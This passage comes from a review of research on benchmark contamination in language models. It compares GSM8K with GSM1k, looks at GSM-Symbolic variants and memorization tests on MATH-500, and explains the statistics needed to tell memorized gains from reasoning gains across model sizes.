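| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B saw only the opening words of a question about how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. It supplied the missing part and correctly answered 7.

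These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included the problems. Being better at mathematics doesn't enable a model to guess the wording of a question, and Qwen could no longer do so on the two newest tests. The three models are nearly the same size, so training data mattered far more here than parameter count could.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether random rewards would help with problems that could not have leaked. They generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those that take five or ten steps. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, eventually surpassing the original model's best of 16 attempts, but did not improve reliably with random rewards. They concluded that on MATH-500, random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized.

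Long arithmetic problems are new, but they also differ from competition mathematics in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't settle the matter. AIME 2025 is more like the original test, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that most of the gain from random rewards disappeared there too.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, replied that contamination can't be the whole explanation. Random rewards also helped a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in one run before training became unstable. Random rewards did not produce similar gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although that model may also have seen the test. Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the model matters. If n of G sampled answers are correct, random rewards reduce the total credit those answers should receive by an expected n(G − n)/G. With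 16 answers, the expected loss falls from 4 when half are correct to 1.75 when 14 are.

The formula helps explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why they improve. The expected loss equals all the credit that correct answers would have received from accurate rewards, so random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average. The two new cases are also weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and the model that taught the distilled version show signs of contamination on MATH-500. And if larger models memorize more, the 1.5B Qwen model may have failed to gain because it remembered fewer of the problems. Running the partial-question test on both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math would help decide between these explanations.

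*Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause of the gains open. The evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500 doesn't depend on what caused them. But that evidence doesn't show how much of Qwen's original score came from memory, since the model could probably have solved many of the memorized problems anyway. Wu and colleagues themselves describe its performance on the newest tests as strong.

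### Telling memory from reasoning across sizes

The gap between public and fresh scores can hide an increase in memorization when reasoning also improves. Suppose a small model can solve 40% of the problems and has memorized answers to 10% of the rest, so it scores 46% on the public test. A larger model can solve 80% and has memorized answers to 30% of the rest, so it scores 86%. The gap is 6 points for both models, although m, the memorized share of the problems a model can't solve, has tripled. For this reason, m is worth calculating for each model size, as long as the public and fresh problems are equally hard.

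The clearest sign of memorization would be m rising with model size while scores rise only on the original wording. Completion of partial questions should also rise with size on the old benchmark but stay near zero on a newer one. The study of GSM1k, a newly written counterpart of GSM8K, used a related measure, the probability a model assigns to the original questions. Another check is to make sampling more random, so that models choose less probable tokens more often. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, this roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The models tested were tiny, so this check is not enough on its own for large models.

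If larger models improved equally on fresh and reworded problems, that would be evidence against memory as the explanation. But rewording alone doesn't fully control for memory, because in Singh's experiment most of the benefit of having seen the questions remained after they were reworded. Larger models' better completion of old questions also doesn't rule out better reasoning, since a model can both remember a problem and know how to solve it.

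Statistical tests for memorized questions work poorly when a model has seen a question only a few times. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard detectors did little better than chance on questions an 8B model had seen once, but were almost perfect on those it had seen at least 64 times. The paper proposes that developers plant some test questions in the training data at known rates, which would let them estimate how much the other leaks raised the score. The correction also has to account for difficulty, because a leak raises the score more on hard questions, which the model would otherwise be more likely to get wrong.

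*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes the simpler adjustment of counting every leaked item as wrong. This underestimates a model that could have solved some of those items without the leak, and if larger models reveal more leaked items, it will make the growth curve too flat. The public score is too high. If the list of leaked items is complete and the leak never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model's score without the leak lies between the adjusted score and the public one.

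## Whether scores hold on newly written and altered problems

If a model's score on GSM8K came from leaked questions or practice on familiar ones, the score should fall on new questions of the same kind. The data company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check such questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting test, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems.

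### A second GSM8K

Each GSM1k writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps and had to write a new one that took as many, without help from a language model. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. One of the new problems asks how much a street musician spends on guitar strings in a year if he breaks three a week and each costs $3. GSM1k therefore tests whether models can apply familiar methods to unpublished problems.

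Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded any problem where their answer differed from it. This check and a final audit cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since models make more mistakes with large numbers.

In one check of the match, people saw sets of five problems, four old and one new, and picked out the new one 21.83% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and over 1,205 attempts a difference this small could easily be chance. In another check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, which suggests the new problems are no harder and perhaps slightly easier. But individual results varied by about one problem either way, and with so few people the data would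 also fit new problems that take about 10% longer to solve.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the old and new problems. This is weak evidence, at least for GPT-2, because its largest version solved less than 1% of either set. Pythia-12B's training text is also older than GSM8K, and it solved 3.6% of the old problems and 2.5% of the new ones. That difference may be chance, or the new problems may be a little harder for weak models. Several strong models did equally well on both sets, so the new problems can't be much harder for strong models.

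### Old and new scores at each size

The results below come from the paper's appendix. Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Llama 2 are base models, and the others are instruction-tuned. Mistral Large and the Claude models have no published sizes, and the Claude models are listed in order of price.

| Family | Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 points |
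| | Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| | Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| | Phi-3 medium (14B) | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 35.3% | 32.9% | 2.5 |
| | Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3.0 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B (141B) | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
| | Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 14.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 |
| | 13B | 23.6% | 24.6% | −1.1 |
| | 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
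| Llama 3 | 8B | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| | 70B | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku | 78.5% | 77.6% | 0.9 |
| | Sonnet | 71.9% | 73.5% | −1.6 |
| | Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Almost all of the improvement with size carried over to the new problems. Between the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, the score rose by 41 points on the public problems and 43 on the new ones. For Llama 3, the rises were 16 and 21 points, and from Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x22B both were about 52. The Phi models improved by 55 points on the public problems and 58 on the new ones, but Microsoft changed its recipe between versions, so not all of that improvement is due to size. Llama 2 gives the clearest evidence on size because its models were all trained on the same number of tokens. Fitting to GSM8K's own questions can't explain most of the improvement in these families.

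The public scores were still generally somewhat too high. Of the 63 models in the appendix, 52 did worse on the new problems, although many of the differences are small enough to be chance. The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. (The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points.) Such a drop may be weak evidence about whether a model can reason at all. Phi-2 lost 6 points, more than most, yet solved just over half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

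The gaps for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern. The standard prompt includes five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. With a different prompt that used examples from elsewhere, Phi-2's gap fell from 6.3 to 3.4 points and Llama 3 8B's from 6.2 to 2.3, but DeepSeek-Math-7B went from scoring 3 points better on the new problems to 6 points worse. Gaps also vary between versions of the same model. In the table's Phi-3 models, which accept shorter inputs, the gap shrinks with size, but in the long-input versions it grows from 1.1 points in mini to 4.4 in medium.

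### Why the strongest models show so little gap

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps of frontier models, the most capable at the time. These models may reason well enough to solve new grade-school problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because of Mistral Large, which they describe as the only Mistral model without a gap. It seems unlikely that Mistral would have cleaned the data only for its largest model.

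The appendix weakens this argument. The grading program takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it marks some correct responses wrong. When people graded the responses instead, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from about 80% to 95% on both tests, and Mistral Large scored 89.2% on the old problems and 87.5% on the new ones, a gap of 1.7 points. Of the eleven models checked this way, only CodeLlama 34B had a larger gap. Mixtral 8x22B's gap under automatic grading was not much larger than Mistral Large's, at 2.6 points. With the second prompt, several smaller Mistral models had almost no gap.

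Llama 3 is better evidence for the first explanation. Meta trained the 8B and 70B models on the same text, so more careful filtering can't explain why the larger one had the smaller gap. The same is true of Xwin-Math, a set of Llama 2 models that other developers fine-tuned for mathematics. Its gaps were 6.0 points at 7B, 6.4 at 13B and 3.4 at 70B.

But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model remembers less. A better measure is m, the share of the problems a model would otherwise miss that it gets right on the public test. From the smallest model to the largest, m hardly changes for Xwin-Math (12%, 16% and 15%), appears to rise for the Mistral models with known sizes (4%, 8% and 17%), and falls for Llama 3 (20% to 14%). The estimates for the strongest models are very rough because those models miss so few problems. Overall, the estimates don't show that larger models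 benefit more from having seen GSM8K, but they don't rule it out.

### Whether memorized questions explain the gaps

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that scores alone can't show whether a gap in performance between old and new problems comes from memorization, an imperfect match between the two sets, or the model's adaptation to GSM8K's surface conventions.

Zhang and colleagues looked for memorization by measuring how probable each model finds the text of GSM8K's test questions. For a question with c characters, they calculated

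(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Dividing by the number of characters allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. A model that has trained on a question will usually find it more probable, so if memorization causes the gaps, models with higher values should have larger ones.

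They did, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was almost certainly 0.36, as the paper's main analysis reports, although the abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6. The paper reports a p-value of 0.03, which a correlation of 0.36 would produce with about 36 models and a correlation of 0.6 with only about 13. The researchers evaluated several dozen open models, the kind for which they could calculate these probabilities. A correlation of 0.36 has a square of about 0.13, so the measure accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in how the models rank by gap.

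Some models were exceptions. Of all the models, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B assigned the test questions the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest gaps, 7.2 points, but assigned the questions a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores individual steps of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring gave it the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems without the questions themselves. The Llemma models assigned the questions a high probability but had almost no gap. Their training data is public, and their developers had found a very small number of GSM8K examples in it.

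These cases suggest that leaked questions are only part of the cause. Training on similar problems and choosing checkpoints by their GSM8K scores could also produce a gap. A few leaked examples may not affect the score, which agrees with Bordt and colleagues' findings on forgetting. The measure is also imprecise, since a model trained on many word problems will assign GSM8K a high probability even if it was never trained on the test. Subtracting the value for GSM1k would help correct for this.

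Scale AI at first kept GSM1k private and promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. The dataset, *gsm1k*, is now public on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with files dated about March 2025, though a Scale AI leaderboard page still describes only 50 of the questions as public. The problems are no longer a fresh test for models trained since then. Scale also planned to keep testing new releases, but nobody seems to have published a comparison like the table above for newer model families. Such a comparison would probably reveal little about the top models, because the best models of 2024 already scored about 95%.

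### New names and numbers

Altering old problems takes much less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. In one question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube (14). The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with variables, and adds conditions that keep the answer a sensible whole number. The researchers generated 50 variants of each question, or 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on them.

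Most models did worse on the variants than on GSM8K. Gemma 2 lost 7.4 points at 2B, 6.2 at 9B and 1.4 at 27B. GPT-4o mini lost 2.4 points and GPT-4o lost 0.3. But size didn't help in every family. Phi-3 lost 3.0 points at 3.8B and 4.8 at both 7B and 14B, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview lost more than the cheaper o1-mini.

Changing only the names made little difference. Gemma 2 9B solved 87.0% of the 100 original questions, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. A model that needed the exact wording to recall an answer should have scored lower with new names. New numbers could lower the score because the model remembers the calculation with the original numbers, or simply because the new ones are harder to work with.

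Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that the models imitate steps seen in training rather than reason formally. They also cited the variation in a model's score between sets of variants as evidence. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied that variation should be expected unless a model's arithmetic is perfect. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with 3 for Gemma.

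### Whether the variants are harder

The toy problem also shows that the variants may not match the originals in difficulty. Its template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't generate the original question, where the total is 62 and the answer 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate how much the larger numbers would lower accuracy on this problem. For Phi-3.5 mini, the estimated chance of getting all the arithmetic right fell from 86.6% with more suitable ranges to 82.1% with the template's. If the other templates have the same fault, that 4.5-point drop would account for most of the 5.9 points the model lost over all the questions. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated loss was 0.8 points, and the instruction-tuned model did slightly better on the variants than on the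 100 originals.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, looked at all the templates. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted, for each model,

log-odds of a correct answer = aₖ + b·V

where aₖ is the baseline for template k, and V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The number of interest is b, the effect of using a variant once the difficulty of the underlying question is taken out. The 50 variants of a question are not independent, because a model that misunderstands one will often misunderstand the rest. To allow for this, the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times, not single questions.

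Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The two largest, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, did not, but neither did many of the small ones.

Długosz and colleagues then added a measure of how large the numbers are, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question. This sum is about 5.1 for Sophie's original question and would be about 7.6 for a variant with 64 blocks, 37 animals, 52 rings and 301 toys in total. The variants had larger numbers overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After they adjusted for number size, the effect of using a variant was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

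The remaining effects seem to have different causes. Phi-2 did significantly worse on the variants when it explained its steps in words, but not when it wrote a short Python program, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Hosseini and colleagues found something similar when Llama 3 8B solved chained problems in code. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the effect appeared only with the standard prompt, and large numbers made little difference. The only explanation the researchers found for these two models' results was reliance on patterns from training.

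The 12 of 20 models without a significant drop may still have lost some accuracy, because with 100 original questions, a real drop of three or four points will often fail to reach significance. The reanalysis also covers only models below 30 billion parameters, none of them recent. Still, it undermines the use of any one model's drop as proof that the model can't reason.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise estimate of the average drop, using newer model families. It rebuilt the templates in 15 languages and tested dozens of open models, including several sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 2. It also corrected unclear questions, such as one that asked how much more likely one roll of a die was than another, where both 200 percent and 25 percentage points were defensible answers. Across all languages, models scored 3.14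 points lower on the variants than on the originals. In English the difference was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.0, so it may be zero.

The drop on variants was unrelated to a model's overall accuracy (r = −0.02). Since larger models were more accurate, this is no evidence that they depend more on the original numbers. They also solved many more of the variants. By the study's estimates, each doubling of parameter count within a family multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.6, for a model with its reasoning mode off and a language with an average amount of text on the web. Using a variant lowered the log-odds by 0.30, which roughly a quarter more parameters would offset under the same conditions. The effect of model size was smaller in languages with more text, such as English.

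Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves its wording and method intact. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a way to change its meaning as well. All 14 recent models tested did worse on problems altered this way than on the originals, which came from GSM8K and benchmarks derived from it. The method can also be applied to other kinds of questions, where the drop in scores seemed to depend on the benchmark's age. Scores fell on altered versions of several older tests, barely fell on those of LogicBench, from 2024, and did not fall on those of a test from November 2025. If altering a problem always made it harder, scores on the newest test should have fallen too. Familiarity with the older questions is a plausible reason for the difference, although the tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

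### Longer problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the length of the problems. In a typical one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the task is to find the price of a 60-minute call ($31). The shortened version drops the second rate. A longer version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, which lowers the price to $24. The longest also adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, so the answer is $18.

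| Model | One clause fewer | Standard | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 89.6% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |

Accuracy fell faster with each added clause, which the researchers saw as further evidence of pattern matching. Longer solutions inevitably reduce accuracy somewhat, but if every clause added one equally hard step, the losses should shrink slightly as problems get longer. Gemma instead lost 5, then 11, then 26 points, partly because a clause can add several steps. In the phone problem, the third rate means splitting the call into three parts, and the discount requires a comparison as well as a multiplication. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that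 clauses and steps don't correspond exactly, so the table can't show whether the models also became worse at each step.

The differences between columns matter more for the question of size. GPT-4o led GPT-4o mini by 2 points on the shortest problems and by almost 16 on the longest. The gap between the two Phi models also grew, from 2 points to 8, though they come from slightly different releases. The larger models' advantage thus grew as problems became less like the originals, as it did in the chained problems of Hosseini and colleagues. They should have lost that advantage if they had merely memorized more of GSM8K.

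### Irrelevant clauses

The paper's most widely discussed result concerns clauses that shouldn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Clauses of this kind lowered every model's score substantially. Phi-3 lost 65.7 points at 3.8B parameters and 57.8 at 14B. Gemma 2 lost 31.8 points at 2B, 63.0 at 9B and 59.7 at 27B, though the 2B model started from a lower score. GPT-4o lost 32.0 points and o1-preview lost 17.5. The strongest models held up better, but within the open families extra parameters did little to reduce the loss.

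Worked examples often failed to help. Each model received eight solved versions of the same question, all without the extra clause, followed by the version with it. Phi-3 medium stayed at about 30% and Llama 3 8B at about 19%. But the base model Mistral 7B went from 16% to 63%, and Gemma 2B from 5% to 48%, far above its usual score on GSM8K. These weaker models probably copied the method in the examples and ignored the clause. The instruction-tuned models may have failed because they treated the clause as something the user wanted them to use.

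A retest in March 2026 supports this reading. It covered GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original study's problems with irrelevant clauses, so the retesters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 variants, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. The retesters then kept only the questions whose added clauses GPT-5.5 judged to be truly irrelevant. On these, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none could be distinguished from zero.

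Many of the rejected clauses were unclear or changed the answer. One stated that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's three-point shots and counted them as two-pointers, which changes the total. A clause that passed mentioned that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. If the original test contained many clauses like the basketball one, its scores are weak evidence of whether models can ignore irrelevant information.

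However, the filter kept only 117 of the 945 clauses, about 12%. Claude Opus kept 36% of the same clauses, and agreement between the two judges was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection, which makes the result less dependent on one model's opinion. But both judges are language models. If they tend to consider a clause relevant in the same cases where the tested models would wrongly act on it, the filter removes hard but fair questions along with the unfair ones. The question about Oliver's kiwis, for example, seems fair, because most people would probably include the small ones in the count.

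With 117 questions, the retest could also miss a real drop of several points, but it makes a 30-point drop very unlikely for GPT-4o on clearly irrelevant clauses. Since the two Claude models also lost almost nothing on the filtered questions, the test no longer shows any difference between a small recent model and a large one. A better test of size would compare several models from one family on clauses that people agree are irrelevant.

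## What a comparison of growth curves can and cannot separate

Suppose leaked questions or practice add 0.5 to a model's log-odds of answering correctly on a public test, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The table shows the effect on weaker and stronger models. Its last column gives m, the share of problems the model would otherwise miss but now gets right.

| Fresh test | Public test | Gap | m |
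|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 9.2 points | 11% |
| 50% | 62% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 80% | 87% | 6.8 | 34% |
| 95% | 97% | 1.9 | 38% |

The advantage in log-odds is the same in every row, but from a middling model at 50% to a strong one at 95%, the gap shrinks to less than a sixth while m grows by more than half. Two researchers with the same scores could therefore report that strong models benefit less from having seen the test, if they use the gap, or more, if they use m.

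Each measure suits a different kind of advantage. Memorizing an answer turns a wrong response into a right one, which m captures directly. Familiarity with the style of a test is more like making every question slightly easier, which log-odds describe better. Researchers usually don't know which kind of advantage a model has, so they should choose a measure before looking at the results and also publish the raw scores.

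The ceiling on scores weakens the argument that Zhang and colleagues drew from Mistral Large, which had almost no gap between GSM8K and GSM1k. The two Mixtral models did better on the public GSM8K problems, by 0.13 and 0.22 in log-odds. Mistral Large scored about 85%, and at that level the same differences would produce a gap of only 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Comparing models that all score near 100%

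When models reach the ceiling on a pair of tests, a harder pair can replace them, but harder tests take time to write. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether models' written solutions still distinguish them after their scores no longer do. The paper counts a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year all answered it correctly. A judge, itself a language model, read pairs of correct solutions to saturated questions and compared the models that wrote them. The paper calibrated these comparisons using older models of known ability, then used them to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions.

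Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these predictions had a squared error 5.3 times lower than a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is weak, but when every model gets everything right, no better prediction can be made from scores alone. Scoring solutions one at a time, or measuring simple features such as length, did not significantly beat the baseline.

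The method is less dependable for mathematics, where it failed to improve on the baseline in three of the five half-years tested. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. This matters for growth curves because a developer may train only its larger models to reason at length. The judge might also rate a solution highly when the model has memorized it from a good source, so the method helps more with score ceilings than with leaked problems.

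### How many questions a gap needs

A test is only a sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and another sample of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. A score p on n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between scores on two separate sets of questions, the squared standard errors add. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and GSM1k has 1,205, so for a model that scores about 80% on both, the standard error of the gap is

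√(0.8 × 0.2/1,319 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,205) ≈ 1.6 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3 points either way. For Mistral Large it is 2.8 points, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 1.6 to 2.5 points, the range we would expect from the other Mistral models.

Writing more new problems would reduce the uncertainty only so much, because GSM8K's test set is fixed at 1,319 questions, which alone contribute a margin of error of 2.2 points. Researchers would need about 6,300 questions in each test set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points.

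They can also reduce the noise by having a model answer each question several times and averaging the scores. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, these parts are 1/12 and 1/6. Averaging four answers per question then halves the total variance, but averaging more answers can remove at most two thirds of the original variance.

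Turning off the randomness is not a substitute for averaging repeated answers. Zhang and colleagues ran the open models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token. In a simple true-or-false test, the model then always gets a question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this raises the variance due to the choice of questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one random answer per question, but repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

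The debate about size depends on how much the gap changes between a small model and a large one. If the two models' errors were independent, the margin of error on that change would be about 4.4 points for scores near 80%. But both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. If their results correlate at 0.5 from question to question, the margin falls to about 3.1 points. For this reason, Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question.

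The Llama 3 results show how sampling error and ceilings interact. From the 8B to the 70B model, the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores fell by 4.8 points, slightly more than the margin of error, which is 4.2 points if the errors are independent. In log-odds, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.17, a drop of 0.14 that is within the 0.32 margin of error. The gap in points probably did shrink, but in log-odds the larger model's advantage on the public GSM8K problems may have been as large as the smaller model's.

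All these margins assume that the questions are independent. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62. The same correction applies to tests that generate many variants from one template.

### Pooling a family

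Averaging over a family makes its gap easier to detect, but by less than the number of models suggests. With five independent models, the margin of 3.1 points would fall to 1.4. But if GSM8K's questions happen to be slightly easier than GSM1k's, all five models will show a gap. When the models' errors correlate at ρ, n models are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 and the margin is 2.4 points. Even a hundred models would be worth slightly less than two. Shared errors therefore make the average gap harder to measure, although they make a change in the gap from one size to the next easier to measure.

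Comparing model families helps with this problem because any chance difference in difficulty between the benchmark and the fresh questions is the same for all of them. Zhang and colleagues found gaps at almost every size of Phi and Mistral but not in several other families, so slightly harder fresh questions can't be the whole explanation. This is good evidence about how Microsoft and Mistral trained their models, but much weaker evidence about the effect of size.

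Members of a family also share training data and methods. *PhyloLM* (2024) measures how closely related language models are by comparing their outputs. Relatedness alone predicted an average of 48% of the variance in benchmark scores between models. Five sizes of Phi are therefore more like repeated observations of one training recipe than independent tests, and a pattern found in them may not hold in another family.

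Hierarchical models are a standard way to handle such data. They estimate all the language models' results together and pull the noisiest estimates towards the group's average, which is called partial pooling. For example, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models on three tests, one of which has few questions. Resampling the questions in the usual way gave a 95% interval of −5.9 to +1.0 points for the difference between them, which includes zero even though the models really differed. A hierarchical model reduces the influence of the small, noisy test.

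More questions can't remove every source of error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a hierarchical statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks of AI agents. One of its terms is how much better or worse a model does on a particular benchmark than its general level would predict. Adding questions to a benchmark measures that term more precisely but doesn't make it smaller. If researchers compare only one public test with one fresh test, they can't tell an accidental strength of this kind from a benchmark-specific gain. They need several matched pairs of tests to do that.

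### Lines through a few sizes

Most families have three to six sizes, so a single model can strongly influence a fitted trend. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied whether small AI agents learn from a failed action, such as calling a tool with a missing argument. In all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, recording the failed call and its error message made the model more likely to write the same call again, apparently because the text was now there to copy.

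The effect was weaker in larger models. A straight line fitted to the effect against log model size explained 64% of the variation and reached zero at 37.6 billion parameters, the size at which the error message would stop doing harm. Gumaan reported this number to argue against relying on it. Leaving out one model at a time gave crossing points ranging from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters.

Even that range understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only which of the six models went into the fit. The usual regression formula, applied to the published values, gives a 95% interval for the slope that just includes zero. Six models from four families barely establish a trend, let alone its value more than an order of magnitude above the largest model tested.

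Gumaan relies instead on comparisons within families. The three SmolLM2 models, for example, improved steadily with size. The study gave every model the same failed calls. If each model had been tested on its own mistakes, the larger models would have faced rarer and harder ones, and the trend would have reflected both model size and difficulty. The same problem arises whenever researchers choose test questions based on which models fail them.

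### What else changes with size

Even a precise growth curve doesn't show that parameters caused the growth, because training compute usually rises with them. Ten times the parameters means ten times the compute in a family such as Llama 2, and a hundred times at the Chinchilla ratio. In both cases, size and compute always rise together, so no analysis of the scores can separate their effects.

Models in the same family can differ in training data as well as size. Google trained the 27B version of Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, the 9B version on 8 trillion and the 2B version on 2 trillion. The largest model has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, which actually has 2.6 billion, but by the 6ND rule it used nearly 70 times the compute. In a plot of performance against parameter count, any gain from the extra training data looks like an effect of size.

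Google also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the outputs of a larger one. This usually makes the small model better than ordinary training on the same text would, which flattens the growth curve. If the larger model had memorized parts of a benchmark, the small model could learn some of them too.

Distillation doesn't always make up for other training. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* that a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 5.2% of a set of spatial puzzles, while three models of 32B to 49B that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning solved 10.6 to 11.4%. The researchers conclude that, among models of similar size, how a model learns to reason matters more than its parameter count. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison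 includes only one distilled model, and its base is older than those of some of the other models. But a twofold difference at a similar size is as large as many of the differences attributed to scale in growth curves.

Models of different sizes in the same family can also differ in their later training. Giving every model the same fine-tuning before the test removes some of this variation, but not the effects of different pretraining or long reinforcement learning.

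The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be plotted as its total parameter count or as the number active for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active. Going from Mistral 7B to Mixtral therefore increases size more than sixfold by the total count but less than twofold by the active count. The active count determines the compute, but the total may matter more for how much a model can store. If memorization follows the total and reasoning depends more on the active count, a family that moves from dense models to mixtures could gain more on leaked questions than on fresh ones for reasons that have little to do with size in general.

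### Answer format

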